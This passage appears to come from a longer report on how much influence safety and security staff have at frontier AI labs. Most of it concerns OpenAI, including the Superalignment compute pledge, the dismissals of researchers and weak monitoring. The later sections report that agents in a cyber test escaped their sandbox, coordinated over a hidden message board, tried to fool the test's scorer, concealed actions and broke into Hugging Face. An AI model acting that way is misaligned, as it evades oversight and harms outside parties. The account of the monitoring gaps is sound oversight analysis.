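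A survey of whether managers overrule safety staff would have to include capability researchers, because managers overrule them too. If managers refused half of the safety staff's requests for a delay and half of the capability researchers' requests for more compute, the first figure alone would look like evidence that they neglected safety. The survey would also need to measure how often each person was overruled. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were never implemented, but that 80% would include an auditor who had 49 out of 50 recommendations implemented.

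Confidentiality keeps some of the best-informed people out of interview studies. Many people refused to speak to Ali and colleagues because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who agreed to speak would not let them record the interview. People who have left a company can often speak more freely, but some left because they disagreed with it. William Saunders (2024) told US senators that he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions on its own. Surveys of current staff miss people like him. Jacob Coxon, who signed the 2026 letter as an Anthropic employee, has since resigned, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

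Public testimony also over-represents disputes that ended badly, because people whose managers listen rarely need to take their concerns outside the company. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites US Securities and Exchange Commission data showing that three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem internally. Similarly, Metcalf and colleagues noticed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

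Outside reviewers with access to a company could reach some of the people missing from these interviews and surveys. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews, but warns that staff may censor themselves if everyone gains from a release or a higher company valuation, or if they are unsure what their contracts allow. The company could remove that uncertainty by telling employees before the interviews exactly what they are free to discuss.

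## What happened to safety research teams, 2023 to 2026

Until outside reviewers can question staff in private, the fullest accounts of disputes in frontier labs will come from people who resigned, lost their jobs or testified in court. Most of these accounts concern OpenAI, partly because several of its former leaders testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of the best-documented disputes is about computing power.

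### The compute promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use a great deal of compute to scale up its work. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

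OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was smaller than it sounded. The company expected many teams to contribute to the work, so Superalignment was not entitled to all of the compute. The pledge also covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its compute doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5% of the total by July 2026.

OpenAI also left the timetable unspecified. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023, then ten months later the team would have been due about 17 units under the first schedule, 4 under the second and 1 under the third.

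Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and between budgets researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity. Executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

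The team wanted more compute than it got. But nobody has said how often executives refused capability teams, which were presumably asking for the same chips, so the refusals don't show that executives treated safety worse than other work.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other parts of the company. It described this as integrating their work more deeply with the rest of its research, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

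Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was willing to delay releases over safety. They also wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theories about how to make future ones safe. If they already held that view in 2023, they may have refused the team compute because they expected little from its research, rather than because they cared little about safety. That would be a legitimate reason to turn down a request, but it would not explain why OpenAI left a public promise in place while its executives decided every quarter not to keep it.

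### The board that fired the chief executive

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had the highest formal authority at the company, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email, and only to the three independent directors, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to stop the discussions.

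The directors had not prepared for the reaction to Altman's removal. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return. One director, Helen Toner, answered that its destruction would be consistent with the company's mission, but Sutskever disagreed. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, offered to hire Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him.

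The board could have refused to back down and kept legal control of a company with few staff. Its power to dismiss Altman therefore depended on the directors' willingness to lose OpenAI, and they disagreed about that. The employees' decision was simpler, because both those who trusted Altman and those who mainly wanted to protect the value of their shares had a reason to sign. At least four safety-minded employees, including Leike, appear not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign.

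The crisis is a fairly indirect test of safety staff's influence, because the directors' main complaint was about Altman's honesty. Tasha McCauley, one of the independent directors, testified that they doubted whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A board that depends on the chief executive for information can't oversee safety without that trust, but the directors did not fire Altman for refusing to delay a particular model. Sutskever admitted that he had taken several of the memo's claims from Murati without checking them with the people involved. He had reasons to be tactful about OpenAI when he testified, since he still held shares in it and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

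Altman told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that there had been misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An investigation commissioned after his return concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, though The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give evidence to it. The jury in Musk's case later sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right.

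The crisis is more relevant to a board that wants to block a major release over its executives' objections than to an on-call engineer who pauses a test for a day. Such a pause puts far less at stake, and colleagues are unlikely to threaten to resign over it. OpenAI's current rules allow the board to block a release, but the board would need enough staff support to stay in place after doing so.

The crisis may also have left Superalignment with less compute. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to argue for its share. Five of the six sources thought the compute shortage worsened at this point, while the sixth said it had troubled the team from the start. Both could be true, but if the sixth is right, even Sutskever, a co-founder with a board seat, had been unable to get the promised compute.

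### Later closures at OpenAI

Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI had dismissed two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, although Aschenbrenner links his dismissal to a security warning he had sent to the board. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up equity so he could criticise the company. Over the next two years OpenAI closed or reorganised several more teams.

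| OpenAI team | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more intelligent than people | Closed in May 2024, about 25 people reassigned |
| AGI Readiness | Risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including concentration of power | Closed in late 2024 |
| Mission alignment | Promoting the company's mission to benefit humanity | Closed in early 2026, seven people reassigned |
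| Preparedness | Catastrophic risks from new models | Reportedly closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs there. She saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. She had also seen the company shift its focus from research toward products. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she conceded OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

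Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The closure probably had little effect on how well OpenAI tests its models, which depends much more on the preparedness team. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) attributes that team's reported closure to a restructuring.

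OpenAI's four closures of safety teams in a little over two years could be ordinary reorganization, since fast-growing companies often rearrange their teams. If a lab broke up a fifth of all its teams every year, whatever they worked on, a team would have only a 51% chance of lasting three years, and a lab that started with four safety teams would on average close about two of them in that time. Showing that OpenAI treats safety teams differently would require comparing them with its capability teams, and the company does not publish a history of either.

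Counting closures also makes companies such as xAI look better than they should, because xAI appears to have had no meaningful safety team to close. By May 2024, Google and Meta had both dispersed their safety and responsibility teams across the company, according to Axios, and both argued that the work benefits from being done throughout a company. Neither has faced a trial like Musk's, which may be why outsiders know much less about the arguments behind those changes.

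### Resignations at Anthropic, and the disputes nobody hears about

Anthropic's best-known departures are those of individuals. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026). The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* reported that he warned the "world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises and planned to write poetry and move back to Britain. Fifteen days after his announcement, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. The dates alone are poor evidence of a connection, and Sharma's warning was about much more than AI.

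When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Three safety researchers still working at Anthropic publicly supported him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Senior safety staff could evidently say such things publicly without first resigning, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But Coxon's complaint was mainly about the race itself, so it isn't evidence of how often managers overrule safety staff.

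Publicity also doesn't show whose complaint is best founded. Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. He also points out that people tend to believe claims they hear repeatedly, whether or not the claims are true. Leike made the fewest specific claims and had the most support for them, from several colleagues and a written promise, but he reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience.

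Disputes that end well get little news coverage, which can hide large differences between companies. Suppose safety staff at one company ask for 100 delays a year and managers agree to 80. If staff tell outsiders about 1% of the granted requests and 20% of the refused ones, the public hears about roughly five requests, 83% of them refusals. At a second company, where managers grant only 50 of 100 requests, the public would hear about ten or eleven, 95% of them refusals. The two companies would look almost equally bad in the press, even though the second refuses requests two and a half times as often.

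Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, which OpenAI could at the time take back from former employees who criticised it. A lack of public complaints before that rule changed is therefore weak evidence that safety staff were content.

Superalignment's history shows that a public pledge, a famous leader and a separate department do not guarantee a team its resources, but one case is too few to estimate how often such teams fail to get them.

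### Tests and release dates

Evidence about testing has the same problem, because staff who had enough time to test rarely say so. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about OpenAI's safety record that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October 2026. Relying on The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the July break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The signatories also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter, on 31 August.

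If the report is accurate, the executives gave the release date as their reason, so we don't have to infer their motive from the outcome. The exchange is also closer to the open proxy than anything in Superalignment's history, because the employees had found a fault that the company could have fixed. It doesn't show how much time the executives saved or whether they honestly thought the risk was small.

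On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the July break-in and that its new monitors had flagged the activity more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests better monitoring would have been worth some delay. However, OpenAI built these monitors after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, and monitors designed in the spring might have missed the activity.

An earlier allegation has weaker support. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo had raised the same matter, but he testified that his information came from Murati and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

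Even an exact count of testing days would need careful interpretation. If testers have the same chance of finding a fault on each day, the chance that they find it within T days is about

1 − e^(−T/m)

where m is the average number of days it takes. For a fault that takes 20 days on average, 40 days of testing gives an 86% chance of finding it, and cutting the test to 10 days lowers this to 39%. But if automated tools make the testers four times as fast, 10 days are as good as 40 used to be. A lab could therefore shorten its tests without making them worse, as long as the tools really find the same faults. Automation helps least with problems that take time to appear, such as agents that gradually learn to leave one another messages.

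### The three dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Investigators can read this reasoning to find out why an agent misbehaved, and OpenAI's researchers had used it to study the July break-in. Korbak and Balesni feared that new designs would let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Wang had helped start the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

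Both sides agree on much of what happened. OpenAI was investigating a leak after The Information published a story on 1 September about a less transparent technique in the company's Astra model. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had helped METR investigate the break-in. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

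They disagree about why:

| | What the researcher was told, by their own account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation, so talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets |
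| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | The access was left over from recruiting work, she had asked for its removal, and she reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

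OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, it referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also accepted that Signal was not the only reason, and told The Wall Street Journal that it did not object to Wang having access to the inbox. This makes her dismissal harder to understand, unless OpenAI objected to how she used that access.

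The public still doesn't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who leaked to The Information, or whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs. The last would be the most useful to know, because OpenAI's account would be more convincing if it had also dismissed capability researchers for using Signal with outsiders, and the researchers' account would be more convincing if the company had tolerated this for years. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the three had shared and whether it had dismissed others for raising safety concerns.

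OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which included keeping models' reasoning readable and continuing to work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, observes that the company would probably have said so whether or not it meant it. Its later conduct is better evidence of its intentions. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators. Later in October, it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings.

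The dismissals could discourage safety staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because colleagues have to guess what those reasons were. An employee with $5 million in unvested shares who used to talk freely to outside evaluators might now think that doing so adds two percentage points to her annual chance of losing her job and the shares. Her expected loss would then be $100,000 a year. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise concerns or speak to third parties. The researchers' letter, as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, describes staff as "unclear on where they stand". Clear written rules about contact with evaluators would remove much of that expected loss without requiring OpenAI to discuss anyone's dismissal.

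### One department or many teams

Companies that break up a safety department usually argue that its members will have more influence elsewhere. OpenAI made this argument when it closed Superalignment and again in July 2026. That month, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Mia Glaese, a new vice-president of research and safety, took charge of its safety teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Critics of such changes told Axios in 2024 that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions.

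Some evidence supports Chen's view. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had more success when they reviewed a product at the design stage. A researcher who works with the engineers every day will also hear about a new training environment long before a separate department does. Superalignment also shows that a dedicated team can fail to secure resources.

But a separate team can at least tell when it has failed. Superalignment had a budget, so its leaders could count refused requests and compare what they received with what had been publicly promised. If OpenAI had spread the same 25 people among 25 projects, each project lead might have occasionally put off a safety experiment, and nobody would have had a total shortfall to point to. Embedded staff may also need promotions from managers whose own success depends on the AI model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports separating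 work that is hard to measure from work that is easy to measure, for much the same reason.

The better arrangement probably depends on how long a fault takes to fix. Suppose a lab's models and test environments have 100 faults a year. Engineers can fix 90 of them in an afternoon each, but fixing the other 10 would delay a release.

| | Embedded staff | Separate department |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults found | 80% | 40% |
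| Cheap faults fixed, if the lab fixes all it finds | 72 | 36 |
| Share of expensive findings that the lab acts on | 10% | 50% |
| Expensive faults fixed | 0.8 | 2 |

In this invented example, embedded safety staff fix almost twice as many faults overall, but fewer than half as many of those that are disruptive to fix. A company could truthfully report the first result as proof that its reorganisation had worked. Whether it had become safer would depend on which faults could cause a disaster. An open proxy that takes two days to repair might be disruptive to fix or not, depending on the release date.

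A lab could try to get both advantages by placing safety researchers in model teams while keeping their pay, promotion and right to object under somebody outside research. OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation instead puts the reporting lines for research and safety under Glaese. She can settle disputes between the two quickly, without going to the chief executive, but she also has to weigh one of her responsibilities against the other. When METR investigated the July break-in, Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that they would see too little. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

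## Security warnings at OpenAI and the July 2026 break-in by its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later investigated the break-in. Employees had complained about OpenAI's security for years, but most of them worried about spies and hackers getting in. Their complaints are therefore better evidence of how managers received security warnings than of whether anyone foresaw this accident.

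### What employees had warned about

Five people told Reuters, for its November 2026 investigation reprinted by The Indian Express, that some staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

One worry was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could study projects unrelated to their own work. Its density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, tightly controlled repositories and that the shared one does not contain model weights. Open access also attracts researchers and helps them build on each other's ideas. Researchers notice these benefits every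 day, while a theft may never happen or may go undetected, so a company can keep open access despite many warnings.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. Aschenbrenner then shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That account partly supports his concern, because it means details about GPT-4 were in channels every employee could read.

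The complaint most relevant to the July break-in was that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes. Three people told Reuters this, and said that researchers often modified the tools without anyone consistently testing the changes. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. It also wrote in August that it had tested and validated the sandbox its agents escaped from. Both accounts could be true, since a change made after a test can make a sandbox unsafe.

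The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring during tests gave a more specific warning. They told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by DT Next, that the executives replied that the tests had to move fast to meet release dates, and that no new security measures followed. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

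OpenAI responded unevenly to outsiders who found security flaws. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach internal systems, including the shared code. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September another group reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report made little progress until a member of the group contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. Knowing the right people helped these researchers make faster progress, as it had for the ethics staff in the interview studies.

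In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". Catching a suspect is evidence for the company's claim about its programme, but does not show how many others it missed.

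### Who took charge of the repairs

Stuckey had been head of security since October 2024, but Thibault Sottiaux, a product executive, took charge of the effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. Sottiaux reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, a figure that comes from one person who spoke to Reuters.

The obvious interpretation is that the product side of the company had the influence. If security staff had been asking for more engineers for years, the company already had those engineers and was using them for something else. But any company that needs many engineers quickly has to take them from other work, and a senior product executive may get repairs done faster than a security chief who has to negotiate with every team. The choice of leader also shows that top management had begun to treat security as urgent.

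Knowing whether Stuckey asked for these engineers before July, and what answer he got, would settle the matter, but OpenAI has published nothing about this. If he asked and executives refused, security had little influence until an accident gave it more. If he never asked, he may have misjudged the danger himself.

The arrangement also leaves an executive responsible for products to decide how long the engineers stay. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". Sprints can help clear a backlog, but Repenning and Sterman found that firms fall back into the trap when they again cut the hours spent on maintenance. A better sign of lasting influence would be the number of engineers still working on security a year later, when product teams have started to ask for them back.

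### Six weeks of signals

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet, but they posted messages to one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. During the attack, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for the earlier signals but names few of the people who received them.

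| Date in 2026 | Who saw what | Could they stop the work? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An unnamed internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board | Unpublished; they advised that stopping was unnecessary | Heavy agent activity continued |
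| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found signs of an administrator-level takeover of the server | They could take the server offline, and did | Repairs on 5–6 July; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as the public knows | No alert to act on | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Responders traced an alert about unusual use of credentials to ExploitGym | They could stop the test, and did | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

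The sighting in late May came about 46 days before the attack. OpenAI was still training the model that later drove most of the attack, and its agents had access to the message board and the internet during that training. The company found that training had reinforced communication through unauthorised channels, and that the more serious kind rose sharply during one of the runs. A response in May might therefore have produced a model less inclined to use such channels, as well as closing a gap in the network.

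The apparent lapse in June is harder to explain than the one in May, when the news was not passed from one department to another. On-call responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it on 5 and 6 July. If they had known, they might have treated the July outage as the result of agents working together and not just as a damaged server.

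OpenAI's account also leaves unclear who was in charge on 27 June. The company has not said whom the responders "advised" against stopping a test, or whether they could have stopped it themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

A lack of authority can't explain what happened in July, though. Responders took the server offline on 5 July, the cyber tests stopped, and nobody appears to have objected. They then closed the routes they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. Rebuilding the server happened to clear the message board. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI has not said publicly who approved the restart or whether anyone argued for waiting.

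Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July but did not know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to warn the researchers running the test.

Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the decisive alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as stored passwords and keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had existed and applied to this alert, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read those secrets.

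### Why the tests had weaker monitoring than the products

OpenAI protects its public products with filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds, and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The company ran ExploitGym without these safeguards. Switching off the filters made sense because the test was meant to measure the most a model could do.

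That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts an engineer leaves the agent's score unchanged. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes an OpenAI employee who said that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring had focused on coding agents rather than research. Neither explains why the company chose not to monitor the tests, even though it had removed the other protections from those runs.

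The extra computing needed for monitoring may have been part of the reason. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the break-in added about 20% to the computing it covered. At that rate, a five-day test in the spring would have taken six days on the same chips. An executive worried about a release date might have refused that delay, particularly if the sandbox seemed secure. The executives' reported answer to the two employees fits this explanation, but nobody has published an estimate of how much computing the monitoring would have added at the time.

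OpenAI says the monitors it has since improved, with hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But people did receive an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so the 30-minute rule may matter as much as the monitors.

OpenAI could easily have taken two other precautions. It later found that agents became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when it gave them the instructions and software setup of its public products. It could probably also have told agents to leave everything except the target alone and still measured how well they attacked it.

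The other precaution was to remove broken tasks. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The people who ran the evaluation chose the tasks, not security staff, and removing broken ones didn't require a product manager's agreement.

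### Four explanations

The explanation most critical of OpenAI is that security staff had too little status to get their way. The emails support this, since employees asked for better monitoring and executives cited the release date, and people told Reuters that years of complaints had achieved little. But on 27 June the response staff themselves advised carrying on, and nobody is known to have overruled them. They may have done so because they thought the danger was small or because they knew that stopping a test over an uncertain alert would be unpopular, and only the second reason would show that they lacked influence.

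Poor communication between teams is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This explanation partly overlaps with low status. Staff who expect managers to ignore a warning have less reason to send one, and a fast-growing company has to decide how much of its managers' time to devote to communication between teams.

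OpenAI emphasises how technically surprising the break-in was. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and the company calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate it, called it an "absolutely wild incident" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Their doubts are supported by what happened in September, when OpenAI's latest model reached the internet even though the company had moved many engineers to security and added new safeguards.

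Toner (2026), who was on OpenAI's board until the crisis of 2023, calls it an open secret among AI developers that such an incident was likely and that the best scientists did not know how to prevent it. The employee Booth quoted said that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI for a while and that the company always tried to patch them, a habit that resembles normalisation of deviance. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed off, because agents could connect to a server for software. The size of the attack may well have surprised OpenAI, but some of its staff had seen the message board in May and others in June.

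The remaining possibility is that the decision on 27 June to let the run continue was an ordinary error. On-call staff have to judge many alerts quickly, and some judgements will be wrong even in a careful company. Whether this mistake was forgivable depends partly on how unusual the alert was. The decision would be easy to understand if responders had traced 200 alerts to cyber tests that year and 198 had been harmless, but much harder to excuse if they had seen only three, and never one involving agents that passed messages to each other.

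These explanations can apply to different decisions. If the emails are as The New York Times describes them, pressure to release models is the best available explanation for the weak monitoring, because the executives gave it as their reason. Poor communication is a more convincing explanation for the restart on 7 July, since the leaders in charge lacked a fact that their own on-call staff knew. The evidence is too limited to determine whether error or pressure explains what happened on 27 June. Internal records could help explain all three.

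| Explanation | A record that would support it | A record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low status of security staff | Several requests for monitoring or a pause that managers refused because of cost or dates | Similar requests that managers had granted |
| Poor communication | A note about the May sighting that never left the team | A message showing that response leaders had received it |
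| Technical surprise | A risk assessment from the spring that considered cooperation between agents and judged it very unlikely | Earlier internal reports of agents doing the same thing |
| Ordinary error | On-call notes from 27 June that give reasons and match the handling of similar alerts | Notes that mention pressure to keep the test running |

OpenAI has published none of these records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains almost nothing about what OpenAI employees were thinking. The company said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

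### What the outside investigators were allowed to ask

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

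The investigators' limits matter a great deal for the question of internal influence, because they had no mandate to ask why the test continued. OpenAI confined them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May and the discovery on 19 July. The events of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but the seven agreed questions covered the models' instructions, reasoning, actions and attempts at concealment. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The investigators talked to nine researchers in some depth, but about how the agents had behaved and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

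Wijk and colleagues could not run the model that was mainly responsible, although OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of its scope and terms. They say they disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

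Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI, having let its agents escape, chose the investigators and decided what they saw. This is a fair criticism of a system that relies on voluntary access, but a weaker one of OpenAI, which could have invited nobody. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then asked the investigators back twice and gave them fuller data, which substantially changed their understanding of the attack.

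METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It would examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, but it would not cover most of what happened among the staff. To find out why the test continued after 27 June, someone would have to interview the on-call staff and read their messages to their managers.

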